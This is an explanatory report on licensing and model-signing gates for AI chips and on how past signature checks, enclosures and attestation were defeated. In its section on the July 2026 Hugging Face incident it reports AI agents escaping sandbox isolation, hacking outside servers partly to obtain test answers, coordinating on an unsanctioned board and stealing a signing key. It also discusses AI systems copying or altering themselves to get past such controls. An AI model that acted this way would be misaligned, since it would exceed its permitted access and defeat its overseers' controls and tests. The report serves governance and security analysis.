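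The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could therefore replace the regulator's key with its own. The scheme only works if the manufacturer cooperates, even if somebody else decides who gets a licence.

Petrie thought this would be simpler than NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip wouldn't have to recognise different kinds of work. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He also thought the public description of the H100 implied that it had the necessary security features. No manufacturer is known to have built it. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes.

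### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker can defeat a firmware lock at a single point, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks a signature. Petrie's later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each would control a simple but necessary circuit, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

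The blocks would work independently:

1. When the chip gets power, every block starts with an allowance of zero and creates a random 128-bit number as a challenge.
2. The chip collects the challenges, and its owner passes them to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each challenge and sends it back.
4. Each block checks the signature on its licence and, if it is valid, increases its allowance.
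5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops its circuit, and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

An old licence is useless because it signs an earlier challenge. With the toy signatures from the first section, if a block's challenge is 28, the valid reply is 19. If the next challenge is 9, the block will reject 19 and accept only 15. The circuits that carry these messages have to work while the rest of the chip is locked, but they don't have to be secure, because altering a challenge or a reply only produces a signature that fails.

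The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for a whole block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

In a footnote, Petrie estimates the chance that a challenge repeats one the authoriser has already answered. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. He gives the total as 36 × 10^12 licences, but these numbers multiply to about 3.65 × 10^12. His total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, because there are 3.4 × 10^38 possible challenges. The chance of a repeat is about 1 in 10^26 with the correct total and 1 in 10^25 with his.

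The messages are a bigger practical problem. Petrie puts the challenges at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 challenges of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes, which is still small for one chip. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, however, the authoriser would have to sign a billion licences in each round, or about 23,000 a second at two rounds a day. Petrie also mentions that operators of isolated data centres may object to sending out any random-looking data, since it could conceal secrets.

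He suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that one mathematical breakthrough or design flaw wouldn't unlock all of them. Some could use a counter instead of random numbers. With daily licences, a counter would use up 1,825 one-way fuses in five years.

All of this is still only a proposal. No test of the blocks, in a simulator or on a chip, appears to have been published since. Petrie expects that fitting thousands of them into a GPU's layout would complicate the chip's design, even though they take up so little space.

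### Intel's paid processor features

Chipmakers have sold processors with features that need a licence to work. Intel's On Demand programme offered customers a one-time licence to activate features on its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon server processors, either during manufacture or after purchase. It also offered metered use. According to TechSpot, the features included circuits that speed up data transfers, encryption and databases. The circuits were already on the chip, which authenticated the licence before turning them on.

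*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand as a licensing system already in commercial use, but Intel archived the programme's public code repository on 10 November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* treats this as the end of active development. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature, and suggests that its unpopularity was probably the reason.

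Intel had earlier sold activation codes that unlocked extra cache and other features on a cheap Pentium processor, but according to TechRadar, the hostile reaction soon ended the service. Buyers generally expect to use all the hardware they have paid for.

Intel On Demand showed that a processor can keep a function locked until it receives a licence, which is encouraging for the engineering of AI chip licences. But refusing an AI licence would stop the chip, whereas Intel's customers lost only an optional feature if they were refused a licence. They could also buy a different processor. If a law required licences for all advanced AI chips, buyers would dislike them just as much but couldn't avoid them by choosing another advanced chip.

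### When honest owners lose their chips

A chip that stops when it lacks permission will also stop by accident. To guard against lost connections, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and backup ways to deliver them, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage drive. If chips have weekly licences and request new ones halfway through, they can keep running through an outage of about three days.

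A power cut is harder to recover from. In the 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence, on average about half a week's work, but it can restart with another licence stored in its memory. In the 2025 design, every block goes back to zero, and a saved reply won't work because the blocks create new challenges. If a storm cut off both the power and the internet, a data centre with its own generators could have electricity again within a minute but couldn't compute until somebody reached the authoriser.

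Even normal renewals could be disruptive. Suppose 10,000 chips are training one model, each with a 6.8-day licence that began at a different time. On average, a licence would run out somewhere in the cluster every 59 seconds. Large training jobs usually have to wait if one chip stops, so each chip would need its next licence in advance. Developers already save copies of a model during training to recover from hardware faults, and these copies would also limit the damage if a licence failed. A gate that stopped only the computing circuits' clock and left the memory running would do less damage than one that cut the power.

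The chip may also reject a valid licence. Petrie expects normal chip-testing methods to deal with faulty security blocks, but small error rates add up across so many blocks. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting its licence, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of a failure at every renewal. In a cluster of 10,000 such chips, about 100 would fail each time. The chip could retry after a temporary error, but a permanent fault in one block might ruin the whole chip. Faulty meters cause a similar problem in Petrie's 2024 design. To deter tampering, the chip would discard its remaining allowance if the meter readings disagreed, so an honest owner with a faulty sensor would lose it too.

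The worst accident would be losing every copy of the authoriser's private keys, because no one could then issue another licence and every chip that depended on those keys would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each extra copy is another target for thieves, so he also suggests splitting control among several parties. If any three of five parties could sign a licence, the chips would keep running after two parties lost their keys, and a thief with two keys could not issue licences. Requiring all five signatures would let one lost key or one party's refusal stop every chip. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from loss or theft.

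### From licensing a chip to licensing a model

Each of Petrie's licences allows a particular chip to work for a set time. While the licence is valid, the chip will run any model, including one with its safeguards removed. Petrie leaves licences for particular model weights to future work.

A gate that authorises each piece of work comes closer. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built one on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, along with a small accelerator for multiplying arrays. To start a job, software normally writes 12 values into the accelerator's control registers, including the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, and finally the start command. Here, a separate board encrypts and authenticates the whole list together with a number that can be used only once. The gate checks everything before it passes on any values, and the software has no other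 path to the registers.

In tests with a small language model, which needed 210 jobs for each run, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. After each rejection, it accepted the next approved job without a restart. The gate added about 10 microseconds to each job, which is about 1.4 or 0.5 percent of the 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds that typical jobs took on this accelerator. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the other board took to approve and deliver the jobs, and a data-centre GPU would start far more jobs.

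The approval covers the address of the weights but not the weights themselves. If the list gives 1,000 as their starting address, software can change the weights stored there from 4, 9 and 2 to 4, 9 and 3, and the gate will still release the job. El-Hadedy leaves protecting data in memory to other systems.

To join the two kinds of permission, a licence would need at least two more fields: the signed root of the model's hash tree and a hash of the program that may use the model. A server that offered several models would need a pair of these fields for each. A guarantee processor like the one in the flexHEG designs would then have to ensure that the chip used only those weights. When the licence expired, the chip would stop running the model, so an authority could withdraw approval of the model by not renewing the licence.

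Petrie's security blocks couldn't do this alone. A block that controls an adder receives two numbers at a time and cannot detect which file they came from. The guarantee processor would have to check the model and then unlock the blocks, perhaps with its own signature. This would lose much of the advantage of having thousands of separate locks, because an attacker who got the guarantee processor to approve a forbidden model would not have to defeat any of the blocks.

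## How signature checks have been defeated

Requiring a licence or a signed model doesn't restrict anyone who can bypass the check. No AI chip that requires signed models is known to exist, so there are no known attacks on one, but people have attacked signature checks in game consoles, PCs and servers for decades. They have usually found a mistake in the surrounding code, disturbed the chip at the right moment, or obtained a signing key, and have rarely needed to break the mathematics of a signature.

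### Mistakes in the checking code

The Nintendo Switch, a console released in March 2017, runs on NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip. The chip's boot ROM, the read-only code it runs first, was supposed to start only signed firmware. In April 2018, Kate Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched published a way around this check. The boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB and let the sender decide how much of it to copy (The Register, *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018). An oversized message could overwrite the memory that determined what the processor ran next. The sender could then run any code before any of the chip's restrictions took effect.

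The attack took no laboratory equipment. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, lists physical access to the USB port and a way to restart the device in recovery mode as the only requirements. The protection had lasted about 13 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date*, another group claimed to have found the same flaw first, so the protection probably wouldn't have lasted much longer even without Temkin.

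The factory could make small corrections to the boot ROM, but Threatpost reports that a fuse blown during production blocked any later ones. Nintendo had already shipped about 15 million consoles, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*, and all of them stayed vulnerable. Shaikh reported later that year in *New Nintendo Switch Units Can’t Be Exploited via the “Fusée Gelée” Hack* that only newly made units got a repair. NVIDIA said its GPUs didn't have the flaw, but any chip whose security starts from read-only code carries the same risk.

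Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, have a small controller that ran firmware without checking for a signature. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack that uses this flaw against trusted execution environments that rely on these GPUs. The GPU driver loads the firmware, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could replace it without physical access to the machine. The attacker could then copy protected data at over 40 megabytes a second or alter an AI model's answers. Hasan proposes a signature check that would take 1.34 milliseconds, but he tested it only in a software emulation.

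In February 2025, security researchers at Google disclosed a subtler mistake in how AMD's processors check updates to their microcode, the code inside a processor that determines how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD signs these updates, and the processor recognises AMD's public key by a stored hash. AMD computed this hash with CMAC, a function that resists forgery only as long as its own key stays secret. The affected processors all used the same key, which was an example from a document that NIST had published.

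The researchers could therefore make a different public key with the same hash, just as the weights 6, 8 and 2 have the same toy hash as 4, 9 and 2. With that key they could sign any microcode. As a demonstration, they made the processor's random-number generator return 4 every time.

An attacker needed administrator rights but no special equipment. The flaw had existed for about eight years, since AMD's first Zen processors in 2017. AMD could fix it with an update, but an owner who wanted to load forged microcode could refuse the update. Forged microcode also threatened SEV-SNP, the environment in which the LessWrong author built a proof of concept for checking models. Cloud customers can check AMD's attestation reports to see whether a server has the repaired version.

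### The Xbox One's twelve years

Game consoles are the closest precedent for a gated AI chip, because their security has to work against the owner. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. The Xbox One had by then gone nearly six years without being modified this way.

Microsoft wanted only to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarises a version of Chen's talk. The company assumed that an owner could tamper with every connection on the circuit board, so it designed the console to trust nothing outside the main chip, not even the console's own memory. A security processor inside the chip checked each stage of the start-up, and each key was available only during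 the stage that needed it.

Most of the software was also replaceable. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The security processor's boot ROM couldn't be replaced. Microsoft kept it small, with about 19 kilobytes of executable code according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and added random delays to make precisely timed attacks harder.

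The Xbox One's signature checks held until March 2026, more than twelve years after the console's release. Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen then showed how to defeat them by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage, which can make a processor skip an instruction. One disturbance kept the chip from turning on its memory protection. Another made it jump to code he had supplied, before it had checked any signatures. He could then run unsigned software at every level of the console, as Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports.

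This was much harder than attacking the Switch. Microsoft had disabled the interfaces engineers normally use to observe a chip, so Gaasedelen built his own measuring equipment. Finding usable settings took millions of attempts. Semiconductor Engineering reports that each disturbance worked about 1 percent of the time. Both had to work during the same start, so the chance of success was about 1 in 10,000. If each restart took a second, a success would take a little under three hours on average.

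Microsoft can't repair the consoles it has already sold, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says the attack is limited to the original model. Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, listed protection against such disturbances as a feature of the later Xbox One X. TechSpot expects little practical harm to Microsoft, which has moved on to newer consoles, but mentions speculation that someone might build a small add-on device to automate the attack.

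Twelve years would be more than enough for an AI chip, since Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that each generation drops out of frontier use within about four years. But AI chips would attract much better-funded attackers. If a locked chip would be worth $30,000 unlocked, an attacker with 1,000 of them could spend millions of dollars on unlocking them and still make a profit. Unreliable methods would also be more practical for this attacker than for a gamer who restarts a console every evening, because a data-centre chip that takes three hours to start can then run for weeks.

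### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Owners have also broken protections in servers. In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypted data it sent to memory, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value. An attacker who recorded enough traffic could recognise these values or put old ones back.

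The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the other two teams said their equipment cost under $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked with DDR5, which current servers use. Intel introduced TDX, one of the environments that TEE.fail defeated, as recently as 2023. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. A complete fix would probably need processors that encrypt memory differently.

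TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into the GPU. The GPU's confidential mode relies on the main processor's trusted execution environment, so the researchers extracted the keys that sign that processor's attestation reports. They could then make an unprotected machine appear protected. A developer who trusted a forged report could release an encrypted model's decryption key to a thief.

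The GPU's own memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't simply insert a board between them. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the H100 doesn't encrypt data in this memory during use. The chip's security model excludes attackers who open the package and tap the connections inside, on the grounds that this is highly impractical. That may be a reasonable assumption about a dishonest cloud employee, but it is less convincing about a state that owns thousands of the chips.

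Many of the designs in earlier sections, including Petrie's safeguard against saved licences, depend on attestation reports, though a gate that blocks unsigned models locally wouldn't.

### Leaked and careless keys

In the attacks described so far, the attacker did not have a genuine signing key. An attacker who has one can pass even a check with no flaws.

In spring 2023, extortionists published files stolen from MSI, a maker of PCs and motherboards. Binarly, a firmware security company, found two kinds of private key among them. One kind signed firmware updates for 57 MSI products. The other was for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware before the main processor runs it, and covered 116 products. Anyone could download the keys and sign malicious firmware, but would still have to get it onto a victim's machine. MSI could replace the update keys, but not the Boot Guard keys in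 machines it had already sold, because those keys' hashes were burned into fuses.

A year later Binarly reported that more than 200 device models from companies including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro had been sold with a test key for secure boot still in place. The oldest affected firmware dated from 2012. The key came from American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to PC makers. It was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace it with their own. Somebody had posted the private half of the key online in 2022, protected only by a four-character password. An attacker with that key and administrator rights could get malicious software past secure boot until the owner installed firmware with a new key.

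Neither case required anyone to understand the chips. NVIDIA did similar damage to its own mining limit, without leaking a key, when it signed a driver that turned the limit off. A model gate would be just as vulnerable. The next section covers how to revoke keys and divide control of them.

### Whether to put the checker on the GPU itself

A leaked key defeats a gate wherever the checker is, but the danger of physical attacks depends heavily on the checker's location. If the checker is a separate security chip, it has to send the GPU a "cleared to run" signal. The forum discussion *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* includes the objection that an attacker could record this signal and send it to the GPU again. The GPU could require a different reply each time, but then it would have to do part of the checking itself.

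This is a reason to build the whole checker into the GPU. Petrie and Aarne agree that a checker added to existing hardware may be easier to separate from the processor. To bypass a built-in checker, an attacker with no flaw to exploit and no key would have to interfere with circuits a few nanometres to tens of nanometres across, without damaging the circuits he wanted to use.

A focused ion beam, a machine that fires charged atoms at a chip, can cut connections and add new ones. Engineers already use it to repair prototypes, but whether it works reliably on the most advanced chips is disputed. Microsoft judged it uneconomic to modify the Xbox One's 28-nanometre chip. But according to 3mdeb, Chen also described a group who bought several consoles, removed the chip's layers one at a time and worked out where to drill to disable its security.

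*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that AI chips made on processes below 7 nanometres have features too fine for the gallium beams that most of these machines use. Sceptics reply that gallium beams can make edits of about 7 nanometres, and that helium beams are more precise. Process names are also misleading, since neighbouring transistors and wires on a "5-nanometre" chip are tens of nanometres apart. An attacker could avoid the 15 or so layers of metal wiring on the front of the chip by working from the back. Some future chips may be harder to attack this way because manufacturers plan to put power connections on the back.

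The cost of chip-editing machines is unlikely to stop a state, since university laboratories rent them out for roughly $100 to $350 an hour. By one estimate, a single edit takes less than an hour, plus about a day to prepare the chip. This estimate draws partly on work with a much simpler chip, so editing an H100 could cost far more. Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated such an edit on a leading AI chip or shown that it is impossible.

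If a chip contains a secret key, an attacker can try to read the key, which is easier than altering the circuit. Petrie's main design avoids this because each block needs only a public key. His alternative designs with stored secrets would give each block a different secret, so reading one wouldn't unlock the other blocks.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

Manufacturers can also make the chip harder to reach. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases keys or disables the chip when it detects tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a gate only if inspectors visit and can act on what they find.

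Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect a break-in. A fine wire mesh around the chip changes its electrical resistance if somebody cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, unusual voltages or sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps them working when the server is unplugged. The response must come within milliseconds, before the attacker can disconnect it. The response might be a high-voltage surge or, more experimentally, a small amount of nanothermite that melts part of the chip.

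The enclosure could also work without a battery. The chip could derive a key from slight, random electrical differences in the enclosure's walls, and opening the enclosure would destroy the key. If the chip needed this key to decrypt its firmware, it would then no longer start. But this protection may take seconds to work, and one employee who leaked the decrypted firmware could make it useless for every chip.

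Small security modules already have such protection. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but can't estimate the cost per device.

An AI chip is harder to enclose because it produces so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler would have to be extremely thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler went inside, the wall would need openings for air or liquid, and an attacker might be able to insert a tool through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air holes with metal foam so that there is no straight path through them. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure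 could transfer its heat to another loop outside.

Repairs are the other difficulty. Enclosing a whole rack would be simpler than enclosing each chip, but racks contain many parts that can fail. If a sealed rack holds 72 GPUs and each has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^72, or about 97.5 percent. The manufacturer could include spare GPUs and leave the broken ones in place, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory. Spares work better when all the GPUs connect to central switches than when the chips are linked in a grid, as Google's AI chips are, because one failure in a grid disrupts the routes between the others.

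If technicians may open the enclosure, they need a way to do so without triggering its tamper response. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* gives the example of an electronic lock whose power supply fails, so that nobody can open the box to repair the power supply. In another of its examples, the air conditioning breaks, and the heat might trigger sensitive enclosures and destroy a whole data centre's chips. After a few such failures, which an attacker could cause on purpose, the owner might demand less sensitive enclosures, which would be easier to tamper with.

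In the discussion, the outlook is better for data centres that the authority controls or that several parties watch. Guards, cameras and spot checks would only have to detect a thief, and technicians could open the machines. Stolen chips might take months to put to use, which would leave time to respond. But these measures don't help with chips that smugglers have already taken to an unknown location.

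A strong enclosure also can't make up for a weak check inside it. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, complain that recent research on circuit board tampering often cites console modifications as a motive but rarely discusses security architecture or implementation errors. An enclosure might have kept a Switch owner from reaching some of the board's pins, but the attack used a USB connection that had to stay accessible.

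### One chip or ten thousand

Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs only one way in, while the defender has to block them all. Petrie argues that chips with thousands of separate locks would reverse this. He wants to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, rather than protect every chip, and to do so mainly against a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion and, if possible, against a state.

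Chip-editing prices give a rough test of his argument. The table assumes that each edit takes one machine-hour, at $100 to $350, and excludes preparation. For the design with many locks, it assumes that the attacker must edit 5,001 of the 10,000 blocks on each chip.

| Attack | First chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one lock per chip | 1 hour, $100 to $350 | 10,000 hours, $1 million to $3.5 million |
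| Editing most of 10,000 blocks per chip | 5,001 hours, $0.5 million to $1.8 million | 50 million hours, $5 billion to $18 billion |
| Using a flaw that all the blocks share | Possibly years of research | The same finished attack, repeated on each chip |
| Using a stolen licensing key | The theft | More signatures from the same key |

At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips are worth $300 million. Editing one lock per chip would add little to that, but editing thousands per chip would cost far more than the chips and exceed the secret project's whole budget. It would also keep about 5,700 machines busy for a year. Even if the attacker learned to make ten edits an hour, the work would cost $0.5 billion to $1.8 billion. Petrie's argument holds up well for this kind of attack.

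How many blocks an attacker must defeat is less certain. Petrie says all of them in one place and most of them in another, but it might be fewer. Chipmakers routinely sell GPUs with faulty units switched off, and an attacker might likewise use only the part of a chip he had unlocked. If he unlocked a tenth of each chip, he would need ten times as many chips for the same work. Petrie's defence is to make every path through the chip pass through several blocks, which someone would have to confirm by auditing the layout.

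Redundancy also helps less if an attacker can disturb all the blocks at once. Gaasedelen had to succeed twice in a single start, but a block that wrongly accepts a licence keeps its allowance while the attacker tries again. The attacker therefore doesn't have to open all 10,000 blocks at the same instant, which would be practically impossible. Suppose each voltage disturbance affects the whole chip and opens 1 percent of the blocks that are still locked, the success rate that Gaasedelen's two disturbances each had. Then 69 attempts would open half of the blocks, and about 900 would leave only one or so locked. Petrie proposes that the blocks check licences at random times and reset their allowances to zero when they detect a disturbance. If the detectors work, each attempt would erase the progress made so far.

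Any part the blocks share is a weak point. Petrie's version with a counter needs a high voltage to blow its one-way fuses, and several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies it. He acknowledges that an attacker might disable that circuit. The counters would then stop advancing, and old licences might work again.

A logic flaw shared by every copy of a security block would remove the advantage of having many copies. Temkin had to find the Switch's flaw only once, and about 15 million consoles had it. Similarly, if a chip had 10,000 copies of a flawed block, a message that unlocked one would unlock the rest, on every chip of that type. Mixing different designs would help if the other designs didn't have the same flaw and the attacker couldn't succeed with only the unlocked blocks.

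A saboteur at the manufacturer could create such a flaw deliberately. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. If 1 percent of the chips had been altered, a sample of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. This comparison wouldn't reveal an alteration to the design itself, so somebody would also have to audit the design.

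Someone who steals a licensing key doesn't need access to the chips. The thief could answer the challenges from all 10,000 blocks on a chip with valid signatures, and each block would work as designed. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 100 million signed licences per round, or a little over an hour of signing at 23,000 a second.

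## What a signature vouches for and who would give it

Even if nobody has stolen a key and the chip has no flaws, a valid signature shows only that a key holder signed a particular file. Any further conclusion about the model depends on what the signer checked before signing. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* compares the signature to a website certificate, and people have long assumed that those certificates prove more than they do.

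### What a website certificate attests

A browser that connects to a bank must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank's web address. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, confirms that an applicant controls the address and signs a certificate linking the address to the key. Aas (2015), writing for Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, stated in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that its certificates confirm only that a key belongs to a domain and do not cover the site's content or who runs it. The LessWrong post goes further and treats the certificate as evidence that a site handles its users' data safely.

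Fraudsters took advantage of the difference. TechTarget's *DV certificates abused, but policing may not be possible* reports that Let's Encrypt issued more than 15,000 certificates to sites with "PayPal" in their addresses. Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store judged that more than 99 percent of them were meant for phishing, or tricking visitors into giving away passwords and similar information. The certificates were still accurate if the fraudsters controlled the addresses.

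Aas argued that certificate authorities were badly placed to police content because a site can change much faster than an authority can issue and revoke certificates. Browsers also trusted thousands of authorities, so a fraudster refused by one could apply to another. Let's Encrypt at first checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, because many people were uncomfortable with dropping such checks entirely, but it stopped in January 2019.

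A signed model has one advantage over a website: nobody can change its weights without invalidating the signature. Developers could still shop around for approval, and if chips accepted approvals from 50 certifiers, the least careful one would set the standard. The bigger difference is that no accepted test shows that a model is safe, whereas a certificate authority can test whether an applicant controls a web address, for instance by asking them to put a random number on the site.

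### Three meanings of a model signature

At its simplest, a signature could mean that the weights are the developer's originals. The developer knows whether this is true, and anyone with the file can confirm it by comparing hashes. The LessWrong author falls back on this meaning.

A signature requirement would block some very popular models. Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing models. In late October 2026, the trending entries on its main list, *Models*, included an altered version of Qwen3.8-27B labelled "uncensored", with 1.73 million downloads. The original, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 7.52 million.

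A signature could also mean that the model passed certain tests. The certificate would then have to name the tests and their version, the scores, and the test conditions, such as which tools the model could use. Ammann and Dalrymple point out that outsiders currently can't be confident that a test result came from the model it is attributed to, or that nobody changed the model afterwards. Including the model's hash in the certificate would help with both problems, provided the tester computed the hash from the copy under test. Gomes describes a research system called Laminator, in which hardware attests to properties such as a model's accuracy, so that the tester's word isn't the only evidence.

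It is still unclear whether the tests measure danger. Rohlf (2024) wrote that AI researchers and governments, lacking a better measure, had mostly settled on training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities. He suggested asking an organisation like NIST to develop standard tests. He also doubted that larger models are more dangerous, because he had seen almost no data to support the claim. The Hugging Face incident, described below, is evidence against his view.

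Finally, a signature could mean that the signer permits the model to run. The signer can base this decision on test results and anything else it cares about. A government might permit a model that failed a cybersecurity test because hospitals depend on the model, or refuse one that passed every test because it came from a rival country. The table shows how the three meanings can lead to different results.

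| Model | "Original weights" | "Passed the tests" | "Permitted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's release that passed | Signed | Signed | Probably signed |
| A developer's release that failed | Signed | Refused | Signed if the authority accepts the risk |
| A hobbyist's harmless fine-tuned version | Refused | Refused until somebody tests it | Depends on the rule |
| A published copy with its safeguards removed | Refused | Probably refused | Signed under Kramer's publication rule |

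A chip can't determine what a signature vouches for, because it checks only the model's hash and whether the signature is valid. If a developer's key and a regulator's key both open the gate, a model that failed the regulator's tests will still run with the developer's signature. The chip's firmware would have to specify which key is valid for which statement, and which statements a model needs in order to run.

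### Why an approved model can still do harm

A test covers only a sample of what users will ask. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random requests has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, but a service that handles a million requests a day will give about 100 dangerous answers daily. Testers can search for weaknesses instead of drawing requests at random, but attackers can do the same.

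The weights also determine only part of what a model does. With inputs of 1, 1 and 1, the toy model with the weights 4, 9 and 2 gives 15. With inputs of 1, −1 and 1, it gives −3. The file and its signature are the same in both cases. The inputs to a real language model include its operator's instructions, the user's request, and any notes stored from earlier sessions. The software around the model controls which tools it can use and whether a filter checks its answers. A chatbot that could only write text can run commands on a company's network once somebody gives it a command line there.

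The flexHEG report suggests that a signer could approve the model together with its software and safeguards. Instructions and stored notes are harder to include because they change constantly. Gomes draws a comparison with medical software in the United States, where manufacturers must still handle complaints, correct faults and report problems after a product is approved and on sale. Under a system like that, a signature would be provisional, and the signer would need a way to withdraw it.

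### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities to decide what safeguards they would need. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and most of them from each other. They got around both restrictions and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, partly to find answers to the test.

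An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, was responsible for most of the activity. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also describes a multi-day hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

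A check for approved weights would not by itself have stopped this, because OpenAI was running its own models on purpose and would have signed them. A rule allowing only tested models to run would have needed an exception, since testing a model requires running it. The exception could be narrow, such as permission to use a few named chips for a week with no network connection. But OpenAI had already tried to keep these agents off the internet, and signing their weights would not have strengthened that isolation.

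A gate could have been more useful afterwards. OpenAI's response included quarantining the research model's weights. If the chips had needed a new licence for that model every few days, the company could have enforced the quarantine by not issuing more, even for copies it had overlooked. But it would still have had to notice the problem first, and it connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

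### AI systems that alter or copy themselves

A gated chip would refuse weights that an AI system had altered, and blocking writes to memory would protect the copy already running. This is the most useful thing signing could do against such a system, though older chips without a gate would still run the altered weights.

Signing does much less to stop a system from copying itself unchanged, because the signature remains valid wherever the file goes. To prevent such copying, the permission would have to specify the machine as well as the model. For example, a licence might permit the model with hash 28 to run on chip 12 until Sunday, and chip 13 would not run the same file.

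*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo on what such hardware might do, proposes encrypting weights so that only particular chips can use them. This also works against chips without a gate, since they can't use the encrypted file either. Like the key release described earlier, it fails if the system can find an unencrypted copy.

Gomes goes further and wants the most capable models tied to registered instances, so that nobody can start an extra copy. He cites two research systems for trusted execution environments. TALOS prevents anyone from cloning a running program, and Keyfort can move a protected program to another machine in 0.7 seconds. But that figure is for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data, and a one-terabyte model is about 60 million times larger. A popular chatbot also needs many copies running at once, so the limit would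 have to allow multiple copies and let the operator raise the number as demand grew.

An AI system may not need to change or copy its weights to do harm. In July the agents' commands ran on Hugging Face's servers while the models ran for OpenAI. Hugging Face's machines therefore didn't need GPUs, and a gate on any GPU there would have made no difference. A system can also change its behaviour by leaving itself notes, or hand part of a task to another model that is already signed.

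It might also steal a signing key. On 13 July the agents obtained one from a package server inside OpenAI and used it to forge administrator credentials. That key was not for approving models, but the episode suggests that model-signing keys should be kept on machines that no AI system can reach over a network.

### Who would sign

Only the developer knows at first hand whether weights are original, so it is the natural choice to confirm this. But having it certify that a model is safe is a poor choice, because refusing would mean blocking its own product. Chips would also need a rule about who counts as a developer. If anyone could register a key, a person who removed a model's safeguards could sign the result as the developer of a new model.

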